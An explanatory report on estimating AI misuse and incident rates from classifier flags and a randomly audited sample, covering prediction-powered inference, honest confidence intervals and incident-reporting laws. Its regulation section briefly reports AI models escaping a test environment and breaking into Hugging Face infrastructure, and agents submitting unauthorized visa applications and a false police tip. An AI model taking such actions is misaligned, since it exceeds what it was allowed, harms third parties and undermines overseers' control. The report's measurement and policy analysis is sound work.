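# Estimating AI Misuse and Incident Rates from Flagged Logs and an Audited Random Sample

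## Flags, incidents and the rate a report should state

An AI incident rate is the share of conversations with an AI system, over a stated period, in which a user misused the system or the system itself behaved harmfully. Companies that run chatbots estimate such rates from their deployment logs, the stored record of what users typed and what the model answered. The logs are far too long for people to read, so developers run classifiers, programs that check each conversation for signs of fraud, weapons planning, child abuse and so on, and mark the suspicious ones. Staff then read some of the marked conversations. It is easy to count the conversations that were marked, or those that staff confirmed, but neither count is the number of incidents.

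Survey statistics can correct the classifier's count if reviewers also label a random sample of conversations, whether or not the classifier flagged them. The classifier's average error on that sample estimates how far, and in which direction, its count over the whole log is off. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a family of methods that make this correction and put a confidence interval around the result. *Cross-fitting*, which is often used with PPI, lets developers use the same labels both to train the classifier and to measure its error, by rotating which labels serve each purpose. The mathematics is sound, but a regulator who receives the resulting number still has to know whether its margin of error holds for the case at hand.

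### From log to flag to review

A user might spend thirty messages getting a chatbot to help plan an attack on a neighbour. The service logs the conversation, and a classifier gives the text a score. If the score passes a threshold the developer has chosen, the conversation gets a *flag*. (Some classifiers give a yes or no instead of a score.) OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff then review the flagged conversation, its context and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

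User complaints can also lead to a review, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside automated detection. Complaints probably help less with chatbots than with public posts, because the only person who could complain about a private chat is often the one misusing the chatbot. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) notes that even on the image-sharing site Pinterest, some users do not report harmful content because they went looking for it. If the conversation about the neighbour draws neither a flag nor a complaint, nobody reads it, and it stays in the log as an ordinary chat.

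From here on, an *incident* is a logged conversation that meets a written definition of misuse or harmful model behaviour. Three percentages describe how well a classifier finds incidents. *Recall* is the share of incidents that it flags, the *false positive rate* is the share of non-incidents that it flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are incidents. When incidents are rare, a low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision, though people often assume it does.

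Suppose a developer logs 10,000,000 conversations in a quarter, and 10,000 of them (0.10%) are incidents. Its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%.

| | Incidents | Non-incidents | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 19,980 | 27,980 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 9,970,020 | 9,972,020 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is only about 29%. A developer that reports its flags as incidents gives a rate of 0.28%, which is 2.8 times the true rate. A developer whose staff check every flag and report the 8,000 incidents they confirm gives a rate of 0.08%, which is a fifth too low because 2,000 incidents were never flagged. The undercount is larger if staff can't check every flag. If they have time for only 5,000, picked at random, they will confirm about 1,430 incidents, and next quarter's figure will rise if the company hires more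 reviewers.

The arithmetic behind the flag count is short:

flag rate = recall × incident rate + false positive rate × (1 − incident rate)

With the numbers above, the flag rate is 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.999, or about 0.0028. Most of this comes from false positives, and the classifier would flag 20,000 conversations even if there were no incidents. If incidents doubled to 20,000, flags would rise by only 29%, from 27,980 to 35,960. Dobi and colleagues use the same equation for the errors of a language model that labels Pinterest's content, and point out that the false positive rate matters far more than recall when violations are rare. In their example, the true rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, so roughly half of the content the model marks as violating is marked wrongly.

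Flag counts in real systems can be too high or too low. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran two detectors over 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a public site where people compare chatbots. The detectors flagged 3.00% of user messages as hostile or coercive toward the assistant, but adjusting for the precision of those flags lowered the rate to 0.90%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found an undercount on the social network Bluesky, where people judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts unsafe and the platform's own moderation service had flagged 0.6%.

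Flag counts can also change when the detection tool changes, even if the rate of misuse stays the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flag counts alone would wrongly suggest that misuse had fallen by about half after the switch.

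The equation above can be solved for the incident rate, given recall and the false positive rate, but recall is the harder of the two to estimate. As *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) explains, labels on flagged items are enough to measure precision, but recall requires a random sample from the whole stream, because the missed items are among those nobody reviewed. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 messages that neither of their detectors had flagged and found 4 missed cases, or 13.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. If those 29 were typical of the unflagged messages, even 5.5% would mean more missed cases than flags, but 29 messages are too few to establish that. The 0.90% figure corrects only for false positives.

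A classifier's recall can also vary with the kind of content. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reviews the performance figures OpenAI published for the new image classifier. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A developer that measures recall on a test set and applies it to its logs assumes that the logs contain the same mix of content as the test set.

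### Conversations, messages or users

The example above counts conversations, and counting a different unit would have given a different rate. Any incident rate depends on a *unit* (the thing counted), a *period*, a *population* (all the units the rate covers) and the written definition of an incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest fixing all of these in a single question that names who or what is at risk, the exposure, the event to count and the timeframe. In the example, the question would be "Among conversations logged on this developer's service, how many meet the definition of misuse per quarter?"

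A rate depends heavily on the population of conversations it is measured over. In a worked example by Mengesha and colleagues, the population is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the incident is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. Dividing the same harmful conversations by all US conversations, including those about recipes and homework, would make the rate almost zero. The researchers also warn against raw counts, which combine how readily people report incidents, how much people use the system and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. If incidents double from 10,000 to 20,000 while conversations quadruple, the rate halves.

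We can show how the unit affects the rate by adding some assumptions to the example. Each conversation has ten messages, and each incident contains two offending messages. Each active user has five conversations a week, and no user causes more than one incident a week.

| Unit | Number of units | Units with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 100,000,000 in the quarter | 20,000 | 0.02% |
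| Conversation | 10,000,000 in the quarter | 10,000 | 0.10% |
| Weekly user | about 154,000 in an average week | about 770 | 0.50% |

The same behaviour can be reported as one in 5,000 conversations or one in 200 users. The user figure also depends on how concentrated the misuse is. If each offender produced two incidents a week, it would drop to 0.25% with no change in the conversation rate. Published estimates also differ by unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The gap was narrower in Zeng and colleagues' data, where at least one detector fired on 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations.

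The right unit depends on the harm. Pinterest counts views, so a violating image seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once. This suits public posts but makes little sense for private chats, which have no audience. Messages are a poor unit for harm that builds up slowly because, as OpenAI observes, a message can look harmless when the long conversation around it does not. OpenAI also notes that some patterns appear only across several conversations. A user who splits an attack plan over four chats may therefore produce no incident if each chat is assessed separately. The conversation is still a reasonable compromise. Whichever unit a developer uses, readers need to know it to interpret the rate.

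### What the interval promises

In a *random sample*, reviewers read conversations selected by chance, and every conversation has a known probability of selection. If the developer draws 10,000 conversations with equal probabilities and reviewers label them all without error, they will find 10 incidents on average, though a single draw might contain 6 or 15. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the sample's rate and the true rate. For a simple random sample of n conversations and a true rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 0.032 percentage points.

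A *confidence interval* expresses the scatter as a range. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on each side of the sample's rate, so a sample with exactly 10 incidents gives an interval from about 0.04% to 0.16%. Even with 10,000 conversations read, the upper end is about four times the lower, which is the main reason to look for a method that also uses the classifier's output on the other 9,990,000.

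The 95% means that if the developer drew many random samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. *Coverage* is the proportion that actually do, and it can fall well below 95%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no incidents, and the textbook formula then gives a rate of zero with a margin of error of zero. The real coverage of the nominal 95% interval is therefore about 63%. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found that this standard interval has erratic coverage in many more cases than statisticians had appreciated, and judged the usual textbook rules for when it is safe to use to be untrustworthy.

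### Two meanings of "honest"

An honest developer reports the incidents it found, including those its classifier missed. Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism, and even of legal liability, as a major obstacle to publishing classifier performance. They answer that hiding a risk does not remove it, and that secrecy prevents anyone from telling whether one system is better than another. Looking for missed incidents can also make a developer appear worse than its competitors. In the running example, a developer that looks for them reports a rate of 0.10%, while a competitor with identical traffic that never looks can report 0.08%.

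Statisticians use the word for something else. Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*, is the paper that later authors cite for the usage. An interval is honest if its coverage reaches the stated level in every case under consideration, including the least favourable one. In symbols, with θ for the true value, Cₙ for the interval from a sample of size n, 1 − α for the stated level and Θ for the set of cases considered possible:

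P_θ(θ ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − α for every θ in Θ

Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, require this coverage only as the sample size goes to infinity, but for all of Θ at once. They remark that giving up the second requirement appears to contradict the definition of a confidence set. *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) explains that with a "dishonest" set, the sample size needed for good coverage depends on the unknown truth. The 1,000 conversations have this problem. They would have been plenty for an incident rate of 10% but are far too few for 0.1%, and the developer cannot tell which case applies without already knowing the rate.

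*Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) studies how to estimate a curve at a point. A common version of the honest 95% interval for this problem uses a multiplier of 2.18 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval 11% wider, a small increase. The more awkward requirement is that the analyst must state in advance how irregular the curve might be, because the analyst cannot safely estimate that limit from the data. An honest bound is therefore honest only relative to the set of cases the analyst has declared.

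For incident rates, the set should include every possible rate and classifiers of every quality, even useless ones. Since a regulator receives one report based on one sample, the bound should hold at that sample size, not only as the sample size grows toward infinity.

A scrupulous developer can still publish a worthless bound, for example by labelling 1,000 conversations, finding no misuse and reporting "0%, plus or minus 0". A developer can also compute a valid bound without being candid, by defining misuse so narrowly that hardly anything meets the definition.

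A regulator needs an incident rate that includes missed incidents and has error bounds that hold at their stated confidence level. Can a developer produce one by combining its flags with a random sample of conversations reviewed by humans? Do the bounds still hold when incidents occur in one in a thousand conversations or fewer, reviewers make mistakes, conversations are missing from the logs, the developer would prefer a low number, and the incidents change from one quarter to the next?

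## What developers publish and what regulators ask for

OpenAI has published rates that resemble the ones a regulator needs, but it gave no error bounds and didn't describe checking the figures against a random sample of conversations labelled by people. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those rates equal 150,000 and 70,000 people per 100 million weekly users. OpenAI called the figures its current best estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods matured.

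OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but it published neither the precision nor the recall. It also did not explain whether the 0.15% is the share of users its system flagged or an estimate corrected for the system's errors.

At rates this low, the difference could be large. Suppose the figure is the uncorrected share and the system has a recall of 80%. The true share would be about 0.19% if the system never flagged anyone wrongly, 0.10% if it wrongly flagged 0.07% of the other users, and zero if it wrongly flagged 0.15% of them.

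The figures are also hard to combine. The 0.15% covers only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, but OpenAI's figure for messages, 0.05%, also covers implicit indicators. Some users show signs of more than one kind of distress, so adding the percentages for each kind would count those users more than once.

More importantly, these are not incident rates. A user who talks about suicide isn't misusing the chatbot, and the incident, if there is one, is a harmful reply. OpenAI gives only a relative figure for replies, an estimated 65% drop in the rate of answers about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its guidelines. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. An advantage of relative figures is that if the detector misses the same fraction of bad replies before and after an update, the misses cancel out, but OpenAI did not report whether the fraction stayed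 the same.

In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders found 91% of the new model's answers compliant, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so we can't multiply the 9% failure rate by 0.15% to find out how many users get a harmful reply about suicide. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

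### Referrals, reports and case studies

Most other disclosures are counts. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, give a figure for any earlier quarter, or state how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

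Staff decide whether to refer a case at the end of the review process. OpenAI describes its referral criteria as flexible, since a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. If the count doubles to 400 next quarter, the number of threats may have doubled, the company may have hired more reviewers, or staff may have started to refer vaguer threats.

One of the two cases OpenAI linked to in its announcement concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Anyone deciding whether this conversation was an incident, and of which kind, would need both.

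Limited review capacity may already be lowering the count. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI has promised to publish more, in a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on the second half of 2026. The reports are to cover violence prevention and how well the company's safeguards work, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not listed the metrics, and Rijo observes that its wording lets the company decide which findings are meaningful. OpenAI could keep the promise by publishing either an incident rate with an interval or another referral count.

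OpenAI already publishes regular figures on child abuse material. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that passes such reports to the police. OpenAI explained in an earlier child safety report that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplementary reports, so the figure isn't a count of incidents.

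Companies also publish case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank based in Israel, with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its own models also describes cases without giving rates. Case studies show what misuse looks like, which helps developers write better definitions and train better classifiers. But investigators choose which cases to pursue and publish, so a drop from ten case studies in one report to five in the next is not evidence that misuse has halved.

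### Duties to report single events

Most of the new legal duties concern single, serious events, and "incident" in these laws means something much rarer than a logged conversation that meets a definition of misuse. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) surveys the state and European rules, which appear below with the US federal demand of October 2026.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
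|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
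| US federal task force statement | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately |

The thresholds for mandatory reporting are high. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that California officials did not consider this serious enough for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. A state could therefore receive no reports in a year with many incidents.

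In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which oversees these models. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Specialists disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta call the question unclear. The act's definition of a reportable incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission also counts cybersecurity breaches in its guidance, but that guidance is not binding.

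The US federal process is newer and less settled. It began after Anthropic told the government that its models had taken unauthorized actions on real websites, including submitting 20 visa applications through a State Department form. On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded in a statement that disclosure was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and note that it leaves enforcement and penalties unclear.

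Six days later the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI, according to Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, and that the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents.

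Under the agencies' guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes events caused mainly by an attacker, for instance by planting malicious instructions. A user who tricks a chatbot into helping with fraud would therefore produce an incident in the sense used here, but not a control incident. The guidance also covers near-misses and calls for tamper-resistant logs, which would help anyone who later samples them.

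The administration and the leading AI companies also have a nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that they have set an end-of-December deadline for hiring external safety auditors. These auditors could in principle draw and label a random sample of a company's logs, though "audit" can mean many other things here.

A duty to report each event is right for events as serious as a break-in, because no regulator would accept an estimate of how often an AI agent got into a hospital's records. But a list of events contains only what the developer has noticed. According to Hoefer, for example, an Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have started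 only in September, and would never have started if Anthropic hadn't looked.

GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that they specify which data developers must preserve. These changes would make incident lists longer and probably more useful, but a regulator still couldn't learn from them what share of ten million conversations involved fraud.

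### Duties to report counts or error rates

Two laws deal with routine, high-volume activity. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and similar services, comes closest to requiring a measurement of error. Under Article 15(1)(e), providers that moderate content automatically must publish indicators of their tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. The article does not define that rate, and several definitions could apply to the classifier in the running example, which flagged 8,000 of 10,000 incidents and 19,980 harmless conversations.

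| Possible meaning of "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations that the classifier gets wrong | (19,980 + 2,000) / 10,000,000 | 0.22% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 19,980 / 27,980 | 71% |
| Share of incidents that the classifier misses | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |

The 0.22% error rate is close to useless, even though it looks best. A program that never flagged anything would have a lower error rate, 0.10%, because it would be wrong only about the 10,000 incidents. A regulator would learn more from the share of incidents missed, but Article 15 doesn't require companies to label the unflagged conversations needed to measure it.

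OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows how much the required data differ from an incident rate. If OpenAI removes content and closes the account behind it, it reports two actions, so the total exceeds the number of violations. It lists user complaints under the category the user chose, even when reviewers found a different violation or none. The letter mentions human oversight of automated tools and safeguards against mistakes but gives no error rate. The statistics are in separate standardized templates. OpenAI also cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or periods.

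The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to show users who express suicidal thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these notices they issued in the preceding calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, and it exempts bots that only do customer service.

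Operators don't have to report how many users or conversations they had, so nobody can turn the count into a rate. Operators count notices, so a user who sees four in one long conversation presumably adds four to the total. The law also doesn't specify whether operators should include notices shown to users outside California. Two companies with the same product could count differently and publish very different numbers.

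SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and a random sample labelled by clinicians would surely qualify. But another clause limits the annual report to the count and the protocols. An operator that had estimated how often users express suicidal thoughts, and how often its system misses them, would have no obvious place in the report for those estimates, though it could publish them elsewhere.

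SB 243, Article 15 of the DSA, and the duties to report individual events do not require companies to have people label a random sample of their logs or to report an uncertainty interval for any number.

### How better detection raises the count

A count of notices can also rise because a company has become better at detecting people in need. For example, three chatbot operators might each log 10,000,000 conversations a year, with users expressing suicidal thoughts in 10,000 of them per operator. Each operator's classifier triggers one notice per flagged conversation.

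| Operator | Recall | False positive rate | Notices issued | Conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 50% | 0.01% | 5,999 | 5,000 |
| Careful | 95% | 0.01% | 10,499 | 500 |
| Indiscriminate | 50% | 0.10% | 14,990 | 5,000 |

The two operators have the same users, and the careful one fails a tenth as many of them, but it reports 75% more notices than the lax one. A journalist who compares the two numbers on the state's website could easily conclude that the careful operator's chatbot attracts more suicidal users, or makes more users suicidal. An incident here, in the sense of harmful model behaviour, is a conversation in which the user should have seen a notice and didn't. The law's count includes none of these, only the notices shown correctly and the false alarms.

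The same thing can happen to one company over time. Suppose the lax operator adopts the careful operator's classifier, and in the same year the number of conversations with suicidal thoughts falls from 10,000 to 8,000. It will issue about 8,600 notices, 43% more than before, even though there are a fifth fewer of these conversations.

A high count is not reliable evidence of diligence either. The indiscriminate operator reports the most notices, but two-thirds of them go to users who never expressed suicidal thoughts, and it misses as many people as the lax operator. In this example, raising recall by ten percentage points adds 1,000 notices, as does raising the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points. A better classifier can therefore lower the count if it mainly reduces false alarms. OpenAI's new image classifier is an example, with an estimated 48% fewer flags.

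It is hard to say how much these numbers would influence companies. Under SB 243, a company that let its detection decline to keep its count low would be taking a legal risk, because a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Notices are also easy to show, so an operator worried about being sued might well prefer to issue too many. I suspect the lawsuits matter more than how companies rank on these numbers, but a company can respond to both by issuing plenty of notices and doing little to find the users it misses.

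The same is true of counts of alerts to parents or referrals to police. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of alerts that did not go out. Such failures lower the count, and a reader who saw only the total might mistake the lower number for good news. A mistaken police referral can also seriously harm the person reported, so a company can't simply refer more people to be safe.

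Something similar happened with single events in October, when Anthropic found the visa applications itself and disclosed them, and the task force responded by stating publicly that it would not tolerate delayed notification. A developer that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided the rebuke. Anthropic was only partly being punished for candour, because the Philadelphia police had a fair complaint that the false tip took two months to detect and report. Still, Hoefer warns that a candid incident report could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and frankly.

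Legal protection would make it safer for a company to disclose what it knows, but it wouldn't help a regulator tell a careful operator from an indiscriminate one. The regulator needs the last column of the table to do that, and an operator can fill in that column only if people read some of the conversations in which no notice appeared.

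## Correcting the flag count with a random audited sample

The developer in the running example knows that its classifier flagged 27,980 of 10,000,000 conversations, but not how many incidents went unflagged. To find out, it draws 10,000 conversations at random, flagged or not, and reviewers label every one. Assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes and that the log is complete. A typical sample is a miniature of the log:

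| | Incidents | Non-incidents | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,970 | 9,972 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The classifier flagged 28 of these conversations and the reviewers found 10 incidents, so it overcounted by 18 in 10,000, or 0.18 percentage points. Over the whole log it flagged 0.28%. Subtracting the overcount leaves 0.10%, the true rate. This is the *debiased estimate*:

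debiased estimate = flag rate over the whole log − average of (flag − label) in the audited sample

Flags and labels are both coded as 1 or 0, so a false flag adds 1 to the sum in the last term, a missed incident subtracts 1, and a correctly classified conversation adds nothing.

### Why a bad classifier does not bias the estimate

Write yᵢ for the label that conversation i has or would get from a reviewer, fᵢ for its flag, θ for the average of y over the log (the incident rate) and F for the average of f over the log (the flag rate). In a simple random sample every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the expected value of any sample average is the average over the log. It follows that

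E[sample average of (f − y)] = F − θ

E[debiased estimate] = F − (F − θ) = θ

The proof holds even if the flags are inaccurate. If a broken classifier flagged every conversation, F would be 100%, the sample average of (f − y) would be 99.9%, and the estimate would still be 0.1%. However, the sample must be drawn at random, and the developer must fix the classifier before using the audited labels (training it on those same labels requires extra care). An unbiased estimate is right only on average over many draws, so it still needs a confidence interval.

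With n audited conversations, the variance of the estimate is Var(f − y)/n, and the textbook 95% interval is

debiased estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(f − y)/n)

where the developer estimates the variance from the sample. (Strictly, the variance also shrinks by a factor of 1 − n/N for a log of N conversations, but here that factor is 0.999.) The multiplier 1.96 assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when the sample contains only a handful of incidents.

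### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) gave the approach its current name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and acknowledge that for averages it is the same estimator. They extended it to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and showed how to use the output of any machine-learning model without assumptions about how the model works. An incident rate is an average of ones and zeros, so it doesn't need these extensions. Their variance formula has a second term, Var(f)/N, because they treat the unlabelled data as a sample from a larger population. A developer that has run its classifier over the entire log and wants the rate in that log can drop this term. Keeping it would change the margin of error by less than 0.001 points here.

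In 1970 the statistician Tenenbein proposed a similar design, in which a cheap, fallible device classifies many units and an accurate one also classifies some of them. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) discusses this "double sampling" in connection with the US Department of Agriculture's farm counts. In 2007 the department's survey and its agricultural census disagreed by more than sampling error could explain. The survey had counted some non-farms as farms and some farms as non-farms, the same two kinds of error a classifier makes.

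Specialists in missing data derived the formula differently. They would treat the 9,990,000 unread conversations as records with a missing label. Because the labels are missing at random with known probabilities, the developer can scale up the labels it has and use the classifier's predictions to reduce the noise, a technique called augmented inverse probability weighting. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, show that PPI estimators belong to this class. One of their motivating examples is a social media company that can't label billions of comments by hand. A regulator therefore doesn't have to treat the basic correction as experimental, even though the name PPI is new.

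### How false flags add noise

The 10,000 labels alone give an estimate of 0.10%, plus or minus 0.062 percentage points. The debiased estimate, which also uses the classifier's flags, is the same but less precise, with a margin of error of 0.092 points.

The margin depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Var(y) is about equal to the incident rate, 0.0010. Var(f − y) is about equal to the classifier's error rate, 0.0022, and nine-tenths of the errors are false flags. The sample contains about 20 false flags, give or take four or five, and each extra one lowers the estimate by 0.01 percentage points. If the sample had 26 false flags and the same 10 incidents, the debiased estimate would drop to 0.04%.

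When incidents are rare, the full correction gives a more precise estimate than the audited labels alone only if more than half of the flags are correct, and here only 29% are.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, list this as a limitation of the original method and fix it by giving the flags a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = incident share in the sample + λ × (flag rate over the whole log − flag rate in the sample)

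With λ = 0 this is the estimate from labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is the full correction. The bracket averages zero over repeated draws, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ that the developer fixes in advance. Its variance, multiplied by n, is

Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ* = Cov(y, f) / Var(f)

For yes/no flags, the best weight λ* is the share of flagged conversations that are incidents minus the share of unflagged conversations that are. In the example, λ* is 28.6% − 0.02%, or about 0.29. When incidents are rare, the second share is tiny, so λ* nearly equals the classifier's precision.

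Suppose the sample contains six more flags than expected from the flag rate over the whole log. The extra flags may be incidents, false flags, or some of each. On average 29% of flags are incidents, so the best guess is that the sample has 1.7 incidents too many, and the estimate should come down by 0.017 points. The full correction subtracts 0.06 points, as if every extra flag were an incident.

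The best weight reduces the margin of error from 0.062 points with labels alone to 0.054. The weight doesn't have to be exact. The variance is a parabola in the weight, symmetric about the best value, so any weight between 0 and 0.57 improves on labels alone.

If the developer computes the weight from the sample itself, the weighted estimate is the same as estimating the incident share separately for flagged and unflagged conversations and adding the two parts in proportion to the log:

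(8/28) × 0.28% + (2/9,972) × 99.72% = 0.08% + 0.02% = 0.10%

The first part covers incidents the classifier caught and has a margin of about 0.047 points, based on 28 flagged conversations. The second covers incidents it missed and has a margin of about 0.028 points, based on two missed incidents. Reading more flagged conversations would shrink the first margin with little extra work, but it would require sampling flagged and unflagged conversations at different rates.

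### How many labels the flags save

Putting λ* back into the variance gives

lowest variance = Var(y) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between flag and label. The fraction of labels that the flags save is therefore ρ². Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer this as a rule of thumb for planning studies in which the unlabelled data far outnumber the labels, and checked their formulas against simulations. They also show how to compute ρ² from the incident rate, the recall and the false positive rate, so a regulator can work out what a classifier is worth from figures that developers already use.

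In the running example, ρ is 0.48 and ρ² is about 0.23. With the best weight, the developer would need about 7,700 labels to match the precision of 10,000 labels without the classifier. With the full correction, the developer would need about 22,000.

When incidents are rare, ρ² is close to recall × precision (0.80 × 0.286 = 0.229). Recall and precision therefore affect ρ² equally, which developers might not expect, since safety teams often accept many false flags to catch a few more incidents. The table compares three classifiers on the same log, each with 10,000 audited conversations. The audit labels alone, without the flags, would give ±0.062 points in every row.

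| Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Margin, full correction | Margin, best weight | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.02% | 80% | ±0.039 | ±0.037 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 29% | ±0.092 | ±0.054 | 23% |
| 95% | 2% | 4.5% | ±0.275 | ±0.061 | 4% |

The last classifier misses the fewest incidents and may well be the best one for protecting people. But it is almost useless for estimating the rate, and using it with the full correction makes the estimate much worse. A developer may therefore want a strict threshold for measurement and a looser one for deciding what staff should read. The first row also shows that the choice of weight hardly matters when most flags are right.

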